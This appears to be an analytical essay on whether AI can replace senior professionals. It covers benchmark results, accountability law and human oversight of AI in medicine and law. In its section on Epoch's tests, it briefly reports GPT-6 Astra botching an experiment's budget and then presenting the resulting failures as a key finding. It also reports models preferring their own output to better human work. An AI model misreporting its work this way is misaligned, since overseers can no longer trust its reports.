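In October 2026, Microsoft published results in *Science* for MAI-DxO, a system that coordinates several AI agents acting as a panel of doctors. The agents question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis before settling on one. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83% of a set of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

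The rules for the physicians make a large difference. *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026) reports that physicians got only 22% of the 304 hard cases right without textbooks or internet search. An earlier version of the test, in 2025, allowed no such help, and The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* reported scores of 85% for the AI and 19.9% for the doctors. The AI's lead has since shrunk from 65 points to 47, almost entirely because the doctors could look things up.

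In a real hospital, specialists or teams would handle the hardest cases, and Microsoft did not test either. The AI has therefore beaten generalists at work they would normally refer to others. Its 47-point lead is large enough that specialists could do much better than generalists and still lose, but that would need to be tested. The emergency cases are closer to ordinary practice, so the AI's 33-point lead there is probably the more important result for most doctors.

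The study may also understate what AI can do now. Сизов (2026) explained in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* that much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models. The best results came from GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI has since replaced with stronger models.

Published cases are an imperfect test because an AI may have seen the answers in its training. Forecasting avoids this problem because nobody knows the answers yet. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems on questions from May to August 2026. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie (Wilson, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, 2026). In spring 2025 they had led by 20 points. In September, AI systems also took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup,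 a contest open to people and machines that no AI had won before (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, 2026).

Forecasting seems closer to senior judgment than most tests are, because a forecaster must weigh incomplete evidence about something new. But the organizers of a forecasting test write the questions and set the rules for settling them, so the test doesn't measure the ability to notice a question that a client hadn't thought to ask, which is often what makes a senior adviser valuable.

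### Whole projects and whole jobs

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test made of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for paying clients in 23 fields, including architecture, animation, data analysis and game development. Based on the totals in Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the average project took a professional about 25 hours and cost nearly $600. The AI gets the client's brief and files and must produce the finished product. Human judges compare its version with the professional's, and the score is the share of projects on which they rate the AI's version at least as good.

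In October 2025 the best AI agent scored 2.5% on the index. Scale AI, which helped to build the index, found that 46% of the failures were below professional quality and 36% were incomplete or malformed, with videos cut short or folders left empty. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by mid-2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in November 2026. The best score had risen more than sixteenfold in thirteen months.

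Even a score well below 100% can change what clients do. The Center for AI Safety capped spending on Fable 5 at $150 per project. Suppose a client always tries the AI first and pays a professional $583, the average price, whenever it fails. Trying the AI first saves money if it succeeds on more than 150 / 583 = 26% of projects. Fable 5's success rate was lower than that. Fable 5.2's is well above 26%, so trying it first would save money if it costs about the same to run.

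However, the calculation assumes that the client can recognize a failure for free. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, which it delivered with the project. The 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was malformed, and a client would have had to open the model to find out.

The Center for AI Safety found that AI succeeded about as often on projects that took professionals a long time as on short ones. For example, the models can't yet transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly, but they finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. AI therefore may not work its way up from small projects as a trainee does, and it may fail at some junior tasks long after it has mastered some senior ones. So AI's takeover of junior work doesn't by itself show how soon it will take over senior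 work.

Even a perfect score on the index would not mean that AI could replace freelancers altogether. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the projects are well defined and fairly self-contained. A working designer also has to win clients and find out when they want something other than what the brief describes. The index measures performance on whole projects, which involve more than set cases but are only part of a freelancer's job.

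The research group Epoch AI has come closer to testing AI on a job by giving it the regular tasks of Epoch's own staff, such as designing graphics and planning research, and grading the results by the standard for employees. A score of 100% means that Epoch could hand the task over to AI. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. They did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment, it gave the models it was testing too small a budget, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

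In November Fable 5.2 reached 82%, while GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two were roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

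No model passed any task, but this result understates what AI can do. Epoch had already removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. If Epoch keeps removing tasks once AI can do them, a score of zero will partly reflect how it chooses tasks. However, the models still fail at planning, selection and self-criticism, which are much of what employers pay senior staff for.

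### Rare cases and permission

An AI can make fewer mistakes than a senior expert and still do more harm. Suppose 1 patient in 100 has an unusual case. The AI gets 2% of ordinary cases and 60% of unusual ones wrong, while the expert gets 4% and 20% wrong. Overall, the AI errs in 2.6% of cases and the expert in 4.2%, so the AI would look better in a large random sample. But if a mistake in an unusual case does more than about five times as much harm as one in an ordinary case, patients are safer with the expert.

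Unusual cases are also slow to collect. If an AI handled 300 of them without error, its true error rate could still be as high as 1%, by the statistical rule of thumb that divides three by the number of trials. Finding 300 such cases would take about 30,000 patients. MAI-DxO's results on hard cases are encouraging, but it got about 50 of the 304 wrong. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish what would have happened to patients. Microsoft has arranged a study of real patients with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

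Whether AI is allowed to do an expert's work depends as much on the field as on the AI. Epoch could start automating its charts as soon as AI made them well enough, because a bad chart is unlikely to hurt anyone and no regulator has to approve it. A hospital would need new laws and a willing insurer to automate diagnosis.

### Whether AI works only within existing frameworks

*Borrowed expertise* (July 2026), an essay from the Washington research institute Brookings, gives a reason to think that AI will not reach the top of most fields soon. It uses the historian Thomas Kuhn's distinction between normal science, which solves puzzles within an accepted framework, and the rarer work that replaces the framework. The essay argues that AI is exceptionally good at normal science but does not yet notice when researchers are asking the wrong question. It says successes such as AlphaFold, which predicts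 the shapes of proteins, mostly came after people had framed the problem cleanly.

That autumn AI produced several results that bear on this claim. In October OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that every method of solving a logic puzzle called 3-SAT takes time that grows exponentially with the puzzle's size. The puzzle is to decide whether a long list of simple conditions can all hold at once. Many proofs that other problems are hard had assumed the hypothesis, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explained in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic posted its own refutation, and an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm with no human input. In November a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 question about prime numbers. In December a team of AI agents at Google DeepMind, guided by the mathematician Carlo Pagano,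 proved a case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of 1980s predictions in number theory.

The claim that AI excels mainly within existing frameworks is hard to defend after October. Researchers had built a good part of complexity theory on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and AI showed that it was false. But people had posed all three problems decades or more earlier, and everyone agreed on what would count as an answer. So Brookings may still be right that AI doesn't notice when researchers are asking the wrong question. Epoch's finding that models reused existing ideas gives that view some support.

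But this narrower claim would protect very few jobs, because most senior doctors and lawyers never change the framework of their field. Brookings also says AI is "far less helpful" with a physician's unusual case or a lawyer's unprecedented one. The essay's main evidence is an experiment in which management consultants did about 19 percentage points worse with AI on a task beyond its abilities, because they couldn't tell it was out of its depth and trusted its confident answers. Such misplaced trust is a real danger, but the experiment used an AI that is now several generations old, and for physicians at least, MAI-DxO's score on very hard cases is evidence against Brookings's claim. There is no comparably strong evidence for lawyers yet.

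### Why the overtaking date may stay unclear

The forecasting site Metaculus can find out within months who forecast better. A lawyer who drafts a shareholders' agreement in 2026 may not learn whether a clause was wise until the shareholders have a dispute in 2035, or may never learn. Even then, she won't see how a different clause would have worked. Suppose senior lawyers get a good result in 70% of large cases and an AI gets one in 73%. A researcher would need about 3,500 cases from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If a case takes four years, the AI in the study will be long out of date when the results come in.

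Much of what a senior expert uses is also missing from the files. A partner may know that the client's finance director panics easily, or that the opposing lawyer always settles in the last week. A test that gives an AI only the file can understate its ability because the AI lacks these facts, or overstate it because a tidy file spares the AI the work of finding out what matters.

Experts sometimes disagree about what a good result is. An operation might give an 88-year-old man a few more months of life on average but require several weeks in the hospital. Two excellent surgeons can give him opposite advice without either being wrong about the medicine. A test needs an answer key, so its designers have to leave such cases out or take a side.

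Checking the work can be nearly as hard as doing it. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until it matched human judges on older models. The AI judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.25%. It ranked the models in nearly the right order, but dating AI's progress by its scores would have given too early a date. A profession that hands nearly all its cases to AI will also have no current human results to compare with the AI's.

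Wages provide an indirect measure. If AI had made senior judgment cheap, employers should be paying less for experience. Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero (2026), in *Practice Makes Perfect*, tested a version of this idea with American pay data from 2018 to June 2026. In their model, a worker's output depends on practical knowledge *T* and on codified knowledge *Z*, the kind that people can write down and teach:

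*Z* = *E* + *M*

*E* is the knowledge a worker gained through schooling, and *M* is the knowledge AI supplies. As *M* grows, *E* becomes less scarce and schooling pays less. Practical knowledge then pays more if it complements the kind of knowledge that schooling and AI supply.

The three economists compared the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI with the least exposed quarter. Before ChatGPT, an extra year of schooling raised pay in the most exposed occupations by about 7.5%. That return then fell by about 0.55 percentage points relative to the least exposed occupations. The return to another year of experience rose by 0.26 points for people with three years of experience, did not clearly change for those with fifteen, and fell by 0.12 points for those with twenty-five. They suggest that some of the experience gained over a long career consists of routines that AI has made obsolete.

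These changes are small and don't look like a collapse in the value of judgment. But pay reflects what employers believe an expert is worth, and those beliefs could lag behind what AI can do. The data also end before the autumn results.

### How far each field has come

AI has advanced at different speeds in different fields, and a model that leads in one may not lead in another. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) found that GPT-6 Astra set a record on Epoch's mathematics index but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 on its software index.

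AI is furthest along in mathematics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of very difficult problems, and AI now also settles questions that no one had been able to answer. Rare errors matter less than in medicine because a computer can check a formal proof, and nobody needs a license to publish one. How well AI chooses problems worth solving is still largely untested.

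In software, the test closest to a senior engineer's standard is FrontierCode 2.0, which measures how often a model's changes to a program are good enough for an open-source project to accept. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports scores of 49.1% for Fable 5.2, 42.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 41.1% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. A person would therefore still need to reject or repair about half of the best model's changes, and an engineer's job also includes deciding what to build.

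| Field | Set cases | Whole job | Reliable in rare cases | Acting alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Ahead of experts | Solves famous open problems; choice of problems largely untested | Computers can check formal proofs | Needs no permission |
| Medical diagnosis | Ahead of generalists in simulation; no comparison with specialists | Not shown | Not shown with real patients | A few narrow products |
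| Forecasting | Level with professionals | Not shown | Not shown | Needs no permission |
| Software engineering | About half of changes good enough to accept | Not shown | Not shown | Up to each employer |
| Freelance digital work | Strong in some fields, weak in others | As good as a professional on 41% of projects | Not shown | Up to each client |

None of these tests closely resembles running a lawsuit, so the law firm choosing its graduates for next autumn has to guess from other fields. Mathematics is a poor guide because a court can't check a legal strategy the way a computer checks a proof. Epoch's research tasks are probably a better guide. On those tasks, the best model has gone from 65% to 82% of the employee standard in a few weeks, but it hasn't yet passed any of them.

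## Whether accountability and legal responsibility need competent people

Even if a later model passed every one of Epoch's tasks and a law firm's as well, many people would still want a lawyer to take responsibility for the advice. John Whyte of the American Medical Association made a similar point about medicine, telling Fortune (2026) that it is also "about judgment, context, and accountability". If he is right, experts could be worth training even for work that AI does better than they do.

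### What a signature stands for

When a doctor signs a prescription, patients tend to assume that she is competent to judge whether the drug suits them and has the legal authority to sign. They also tend to assume that she is accountable, meaning she will explain the decision if something goes wrong, and liable, meaning she or her insurer will pay if she was careless.

The people who make a decision, approve it, explain its mistakes and pay for them are often different. In a teaching hospital, a resident may choose the treatment, a supervising physician may sign the order, the medical director may explain a mistake to the family and the hospital's insurer may pay for it. In American federal courts, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer to sign each filing, but people who have no lawyer sign their own, even if they have no legal training.

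The argument from accountability is meant to show that these duties require experts. Someone must answer for a serious decision, and only a person or an organization can do that. Nobody can fairly answer for a decision they don't understand. So there must be people who understand such decisions, and professions have to keep training them.

### Whether the argument holds

Few people dispute that someone must be accountable for serious decisions, but they want different things from accountability. An injured patient may want money, an explanation, or punishment for whoever was careless. In New Zealand, a public accident scheme compensates patients for treatment injuries regardless of fault, and in exchange patients mostly can't sue for compensation. A separate commissioner investigates complaints about care, and that work still requires advisers who know what good care looks like.

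Under current law, only people and organizations can be held responsible for decisions, though legislators could change that. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that advanced robots might one day become "electronic persons", but nothing came of it. Utah officials are studying a more practical idea, which is to license AI somewhat as physicians are licensed. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, lists this option with a "digital residency" that the state would monitor. The state could then revoke a bad system's license, which would protect later patients. But the company that owns the system would bear the financial loss and have to pay any damages.

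The claim about understanding is too strong as stated. The chief executive of an airline answers for a crash even if she can't repair an engine. People accept this because she chose the engineers, paid for their work and could have grounded the fleet. Somebody who works for her understands the repair. If AI did all the repairs and nobody at the airline could tell a good one from a bad one, she could still resign and the airline could still pay compensation, but neither could explain what went wrong. The AI might offer an explanation, but someone would have to decide whether to believe it.

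People also answer for things that nobody fully understands. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before the pharmacologist John Vane showed, in 1971, how it reduces inflammation. They could defend prescribing it because they had seen what it did for patients. A hospital could defend an AI in the same way, by citing trials in which the AI's patients did better than the doctors' patients. Those trials would be a good answer to someone who asks why the hospital uses the system, but a poor one to a daughter who asks why the system gave her father a particular drug when he had a rare condition that the trials excluded.

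The argument supports keeping some people who understand the work, but it doesn't show that every decision needs one of them, because a single expert can answer for a rule that others apply thousands of times.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The broadest legal duty to keep people in charge of AI is in the European Union's AI Act. Article 14 requires the makers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice when it malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to ignore or reverse that output, and to stop the system. The article also mentions automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. Article 26 requires organizations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and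 authority".

Neither article applies yet. An amending law took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), and postponed these duties days before they were due. They will now apply from December 2, 2027, to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Those uses include sorting emergency patients by urgency and helping judges research and interpret the law, but not a law firm's document review. For AI in products already covered by the safety laws in Annex I, the date is August 2028, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

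The Act doesn't specify how much an overseer must know. Its preamble describes competence as including "an adequate level of AI literacy", which a person could acquire in weeks. Interpreting a triage system's output correctly probably takes clinical knowledge as well, but the Act leaves open whether a nurse's knowledge is enough or a senior emergency physician's is needed. Article 14 sets a minimum number of people only for remote biometric identification, such as a camera system recognizing a face. With some exceptions, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

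Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, point out that the Act also does not specify how overseers are to stay competent once AI does the routine work. Such rules exist in other fields. They cite American nuclear reactor operators, who keep an active license only by working at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter. A hospital could comply with Article 26 in 2027 by appointing experienced doctors and still have no qualified doctors to replace them in 2040.

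A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to 15 million euros or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act makes the organization pay and requires a competent person to oversee the AI, so it already treats liability and competence as separate matters.

### What lawyers and doctors must do

The professions put more responsibility on individuals. In July 2024 the American Bar Association issued Formal Opinion 512 on lawyers' use of generative AI. The opinion is advisory because the states make the binding rules, but courts and state bars take such opinions seriously. The association wrote that lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what their AI tools can and can't do, and that they must check the output, with the amount of checking depending on the tool and the task. It also wrote that they may not rely on AI alone to advise clients, negotiate claims or do other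 work that requires a lawyer's own judgment.

The opinion still allows some delegation. A lawyer who wants AI to summarize a large set of contracts can first compare its summaries with a smaller set she has read herself. If they are accurate, she may not have to read the rest. This is already a form of taking responsibility for a method instead of for each document.

In June 2025 the English High Court similarly held in *Ayinde* that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources before using it, just as they would check a trainee's work. The judgment covered two cases. In one, a junior barrister acting for a homeless man had cited five cases that did not exist. In the other, a solicitor had relied on his own client's research, and 18 of the 45 authorities were invented.

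*Ayinde* gives only limited support for training experts. The duty to check that a cited case exists takes diligence but very little senior judgment, because anyone with access to a legal database can do it. Roberts and Wilkins describe how AI's remaining errors become subtler as it improves. A plausible contract clause that is slightly wrong for a particular deal will pass every database check, so a duty to catch that kind of error would require a good lawyer.

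The court thought the barrister's conduct met the threshold for contempt proceedings but decided not to start them, partly because she was very junior and there were questions about who had trained her, supervised her and given her the work. It referred her to her regulator. The judges seem to have assumed that there will always be senior lawyers to supervise junior ones.

For doctors, the main rules concern who may sign orders such as prescriptions. American federal law allows pharmacies to dispense prescription drugs only on the order of "a practitioner licensed by law to administer such drug". States decide who gets a license. A bill introduced in the House of Representatives in January 2025 would let AI count as such a practitioner if a state authorized it and the FDA approved it. Rules like these can keep doctors employed whether or not they are still needed.

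### Liability without an expert

The main objection to the argument from accountability is that liability can work without any expert in the case. If a pacemaker fails, the patient can sue the manufacturer without finding a cardiologist who could have predicted the failure. The manufacturer buys insurance, and the insurer charges more to companies whose products fail often. AI developers could be liable as manufacturers too, and a hospital that saves a lot on salaries could easily afford the premiums.

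European law is moving in this direction. Member states have until December 9, 2026, to apply a revised Product Liability Directive that treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person will have to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless. If the technology makes the defect or its role in the harm excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume the defect. This greatly weakens the idea that injured people need a negligent professional whom they can sue.

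Such a system would still need experts, though. Someone has to tell the court whether the recommendation was bad or the patient was unlucky, and witnesses in medical cases are normally practicing or recently retired specialists. Insurers can do much of their work with statistics, but they also need someone to decide which bad outcomes count as mistakes. A country might need a few hundred such people per specialty, far fewer than it employs now, but they would still need somewhere to learn the work.

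A company can also pay every claim promptly and never find out why its system failed. If the payments cost less than the repair, it has little reason to investigate.

### What people still do in Utah

The closest thing to a live test is in Utah, which can temporarily waive its own rules so that companies can try out AI. Doctronic, a health technology company, uses AI to renew prescriptions that a doctor has already written. The pilot covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure and depression, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The AI may not renew controlled substances or change a dose. Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program* lists exceptions to the state's laws on licensing, professional conduct and telehealth prescribing.

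Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the AI handling a prescription renewal verifies the patient's identity and the prescription, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illness. For the first 250 patients, a physician had to approve each renewal before it went to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, physicians would review every decision afterwards, and from then on they would review 5–10% of renewals each month. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a physician at any point, and the AI must refer complicated or contradictory cases to one.

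The state later made the first step stricter, so each group of drugs now needs 250 prescriptions of its own before it can move to the next step. In April 2026, the pilot, which is the best-known example of AI prescribing, was still in its first phase, in which a physician approves every prescription. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports no serious safety incidents after about three months, but that result mostly reflects how the AI and its reviewers performed together.

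Two other Utah pilots go further in some respects. Legion Health's AI renews psychiatric drugs, and its decisions must match physicians' in more than 98% of the first 250 cases and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Nolla Health's AI may issue first prescriptions for acne creams, but only from treatments the state approved in advance. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes physicians approving prescriptions for the first 100 patients, then reviewing them daily after they are issued for another 500. The state's own rules for such pilots are stricter and call for two physicians to approve each early prescription.

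England has let AI take on some legal work. In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority authorized Garfield.Law, a firm that uses AI to help small businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000. The AI drafts the letters and court papers, and the client must approve each step. The regulator noted that the system would not propose case law, where AI was most likely to invent things. At first, one of the founders, a former litigator, checked every document and planned to check only samples later.

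| Service | What the AI does | Human check at the start | Planned check later | Whose name is on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renews existing prescriptions | Physician approves each one | Review after issue, then 5–10% a month | A licensed physician |
| Legion Health | Renews psychiatric prescriptions | Physician approves each one | Review after issue, then a monthly sample | A licensed physician |
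| Nolla Health | Issues first prescriptions for acne that isn't severe | Physician approves each one | Daily review, then a weekly sample | A licensed physician |
| Garfield.Law | Drafts letters and court papers for small debts | Solicitor checks each one | Sample | Named solicitors |

All of these services still have a professional who is responsible for the work. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that every prescription is issued under the license of a physician, who approves it either directly or "through the protocol" that physicians set for the AI. In the later phases, then, a physician would be responsible for prescriptions that no physician had looked at. Companies must carry insurance that covers the AI or insure themselves, and patients can sue as before.

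The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. It argued that each refill requires a fresh clinical decision, and that patients who keep refilling without one may stay on the wrong drug for years. The state refused because a physician was still reviewing every refill (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026).

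The board described how refills ought to work. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) points out that, in practice, existing rules already allow some renewals from pharmacy records without the prescriber's approval at the time, and telehealth doctors routinely refill drugs for patients they have never treated. An AI that asks eight careful questions may well be an improvement on that. But these practices also show that a doctor's signature didn't always involve much judgment before AI arrived.

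The law is unsettled. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, so it is unclear whether an AI may prescribe at all. The FDA has signaled it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, says in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that courts haven't decided whether an AI company bears the responsibility that a signing doctor normally would, mostly because no one has brought them the question.

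### Blame without control

A signature can also put the blame on the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator of a highly automated system can absorb the blame for a failure and so protect the technology and the company behind it, even though the operator had little control over what happened.

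One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and the reactor lost cooling water. A light on the control panel had gone out, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed, but it meant only that the system had sent the command to close it. Many accounts blamed the operators, who had made real mistakes, but the designers had given them a panel that misled them about whether the valve was closed.

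A doctor who approves an AI's prescriptions could end up in the same position. If she approves 300 in an eight-hour day, she has 96 seconds for each. She will probably catch a wrong name or an absurd dose, but she has no time to notice that a patient's tiredness might be a side effect. If she misses it, the prescription was still issued under her license. The hospital can say that a physician reviewed the case, and the patient may never learn how short the review was.

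High agreement rates don't prove that physicians are checking an AI's work carefully. Physicians who agree with it 99% of the time may be confirming that it is excellent, or they may have stopped reading. Early data from the Doctronic pilot suggest that reviewers agree with the AI about as often as they agree with each other. That is encouraging, but if two careful physicians would agree on only 96% of cases, requiring 98% agreement with the AI can reward reviewers for going along with it. The requirement could also count against an AI that is right when the physicians are wrong.

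Signatures from people who can't judge the work are a serious problem for the argument from accountability. Accountability is supposed to ensure that patients get a true explanation and that the people who take the blame could have acted differently. These signatures can meet a profession's legal duties without doing either. They do give patients someone to sue, but it would be more honest to compensate patients through the company's insurance.

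A physician who signs off on cases through a protocol has real control over what she answers for if she helped write the protocol, sees what happens to patients and can stop the system, even though she never sees most of the cases. If she has only lent her license to the company, she takes the blame for failures she had little power to prevent.

### When the doctor and the AI disagree

Suppose a patient has a blood clot in her lung that is straining her heart. An AI recommends a drug that dissolves clots but can cause bleeding in the brain. Her physician prefers a blood thinner, which is less likely to cause bleeding but leaves the clot in place longer. Her family will ask why he gave up his own judgment if he follows the AI and the drug causes bleeding in her brain, or why he ignored the AI if he overrules it and her heart fails.

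The outcome doesn't show who was right. If 3 in 100 such patients come to serious harm with the clot-dissolving drug and 5 in 100 with the blood thinner, the clot-dissolving drug is the better choice, even for the three who are harmed. American courts therefore ask whether the physician met the *standard of care*, not whether the treatment worked. That standard is roughly what a reasonably competent physician would have done in the same situation.

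If most physicians today would give the blood thinner, the physician is fairly safe in overruling the AI. Price, Gerke and Cohen argued in JAMA in 2019 that this gives doctors a reason to use AI only to confirm what they would do anyway, even when its unusual advice is better. Jurors may be less predictable. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave versions of such a case to about 2,000 American adults. A physician who accepted an AI's advice to provide standard care faced less risk of liability than one who rejected it. But a physician who rejected an AI's advice to provide unusual care, and gave standard care instead, got no similar protection.

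The legal standard of care can also change. In 1932 an American appeals court held the owners of a tugboat, the *T.J. Hooper*, liable for barges it had lost in a storm, because the tug had no working radio to pick up the weather forecast. Few tugs had one at the time, but the court reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Courts usually give more weight to custom in medicine than in shipping, but once good trials showed that the AI chose better than physicians did, ignoring it would become hard to defend. The American Bar Association has written that lawyers may eventually have to use AI to do some tasks competently.

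At that point the physician would need a reason to disagree. Suppose he and the AI disagree about 100 patients, and the AI is right about 70 of them. If he always follows his own judgment, 70 patients get the worse treatment. If he always follows the AI, 30 do. Suppose instead that he overrules the AI only 20 times, when he has information it lacks, such as a recent fall that the patient forgot to mention, and he is right in 15 of those cases. Then 20 patients get the worse treatment (30 − 15 + 5), fewer than under either fixed rule.

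If a physician is right in fewer than half of the cases where he overrides the AI, patients would be better off without him. The law might then require physicians to follow the AI unless they record a specific reason not to, and might later stop requiring a physician at all. Liability would shift toward the hospital, for choosing and maintaining the system, and toward the developer, for defects. The decisive question is whether physicians can tell when an AI with better judgment than theirs is wrong, and a legal duty to sign off on decisions can't give them that ability.

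The right drug also depends on the patient's wishes. She may fear a stroke more than death, in which case the drug with the lower overall risk could be wrong for her. Someone has to find this out and make sure she understands the choice. An AI might become good at that conversation too, and a nurse may be enough, as with the end-of-life conversations Prasad described.

### How many experts, and of what kind

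Accountability is a good reason to keep people who can write the rules an AI works under, check samples of its work, investigate harm and take over the cases it hands to humans. Regulators and courts also need some of these people. They all need nearly the full judgment of a senior expert, because an auditor who has only learned to operate the AI can't tell when it is wrong.

The Utah rules give a rough idea of how many experts this would take. If the AI passes 10% of cases to experts and they check 5% of the rest, they see 14.5 of every 100 cases. If a profession of 1,000 senior experts worked this way and each case took as long as before, about 145 would be enough. But the cases the AI passes on would probably be harder, and if they took three times as long, the profession would need about 345.

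If 5% leave each year, 145 seniors need about 7 replacements a year and 345 need about 17, compared with 50 for the original 1,000. If training takes ten years, roughly 70 to 170 people would be in training at any time, instead of 500, before allowing for dropouts. A few dozen more seniors might serve as regulators and expert witnesses. These figures are guesses for a profession whose work resembles prescription renewals. Surgery or litigation could easily need more people.

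Accountability is therefore a reason for the law firm to keep hiring some graduates and to teach them to judge whole cases, but not to hire a full intake. These numbers are also sufficient only if the AI keeps working. Under Utah's rules for acne treatment, a physician must review every prescription again after a severe adverse event, and a profession of 145 people could not suddenly do the work of 1,000.

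## Human skill as a fallback when AI fails

Another reason to keep training people, whoever takes the blame for decisions, is that even an AI better than every expert will sometimes be unavailable or face cases it can't handle. Patients will still arrive and court deadlines will still pass, so people will have to do the work. A profession that has shrunk from 1,000 senior experts to 145 would have too few people to do it, and new experts would need ten years to develop the necessary judgment.

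### How an organization can lose its AI

A hospital that rents its diagnostic AI over the internet can lose access if the technology breaks or if a supplier or government cuts it off. Both have happened with other software. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and many hospitals postponed operations. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on the refiner. Microsoft restored the services about a week later, after Nayara had gone to court.

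An AI can also keep running but be given work it can't do, such as a new disease or a contract under a law that changed last month. This is harder to deal with because nothing visibly stops. In Gan and Gan's example from software, a program can compile even though the tool that scans it for flaws has failed to analyze the code, so work carries on without the check.

In *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, Rohde (2026) argues that managers overlook such risks because they take AI's visible output as proof that they have replaced the skill behind it. The paper has no new data, but it offers a plausible account of how a firm could learn of its dependence only in a crisis.

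The argument for keeping people as a backup holds only if the work can't wait, no other machine can take over, and the people available are still skilled enough to help.

### Why reliability matters more than capability

An AI can become much more capable without reducing the need for a fallback at all. Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, show why with a model of a firm that uses AI over two periods. Let α be the share of a day's tasks that the AI completes correctly when it works, and *s* the smaller share that a worker completes without it. The AI fails with probability π. The firm chooses *h*, how far to involve the worker in the AI's work, from 0 to 1:

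output when the AI works = α + δ*h*(*s* − α)

output when the AI fails = *s*

The number δ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the worker's involvement changes the result. Because she is worse than the AI, involving her lowers output today. If she can't leave for another employer, the firm's only reason to involve her is that practice maintains the skill the firm will need when the AI fails.

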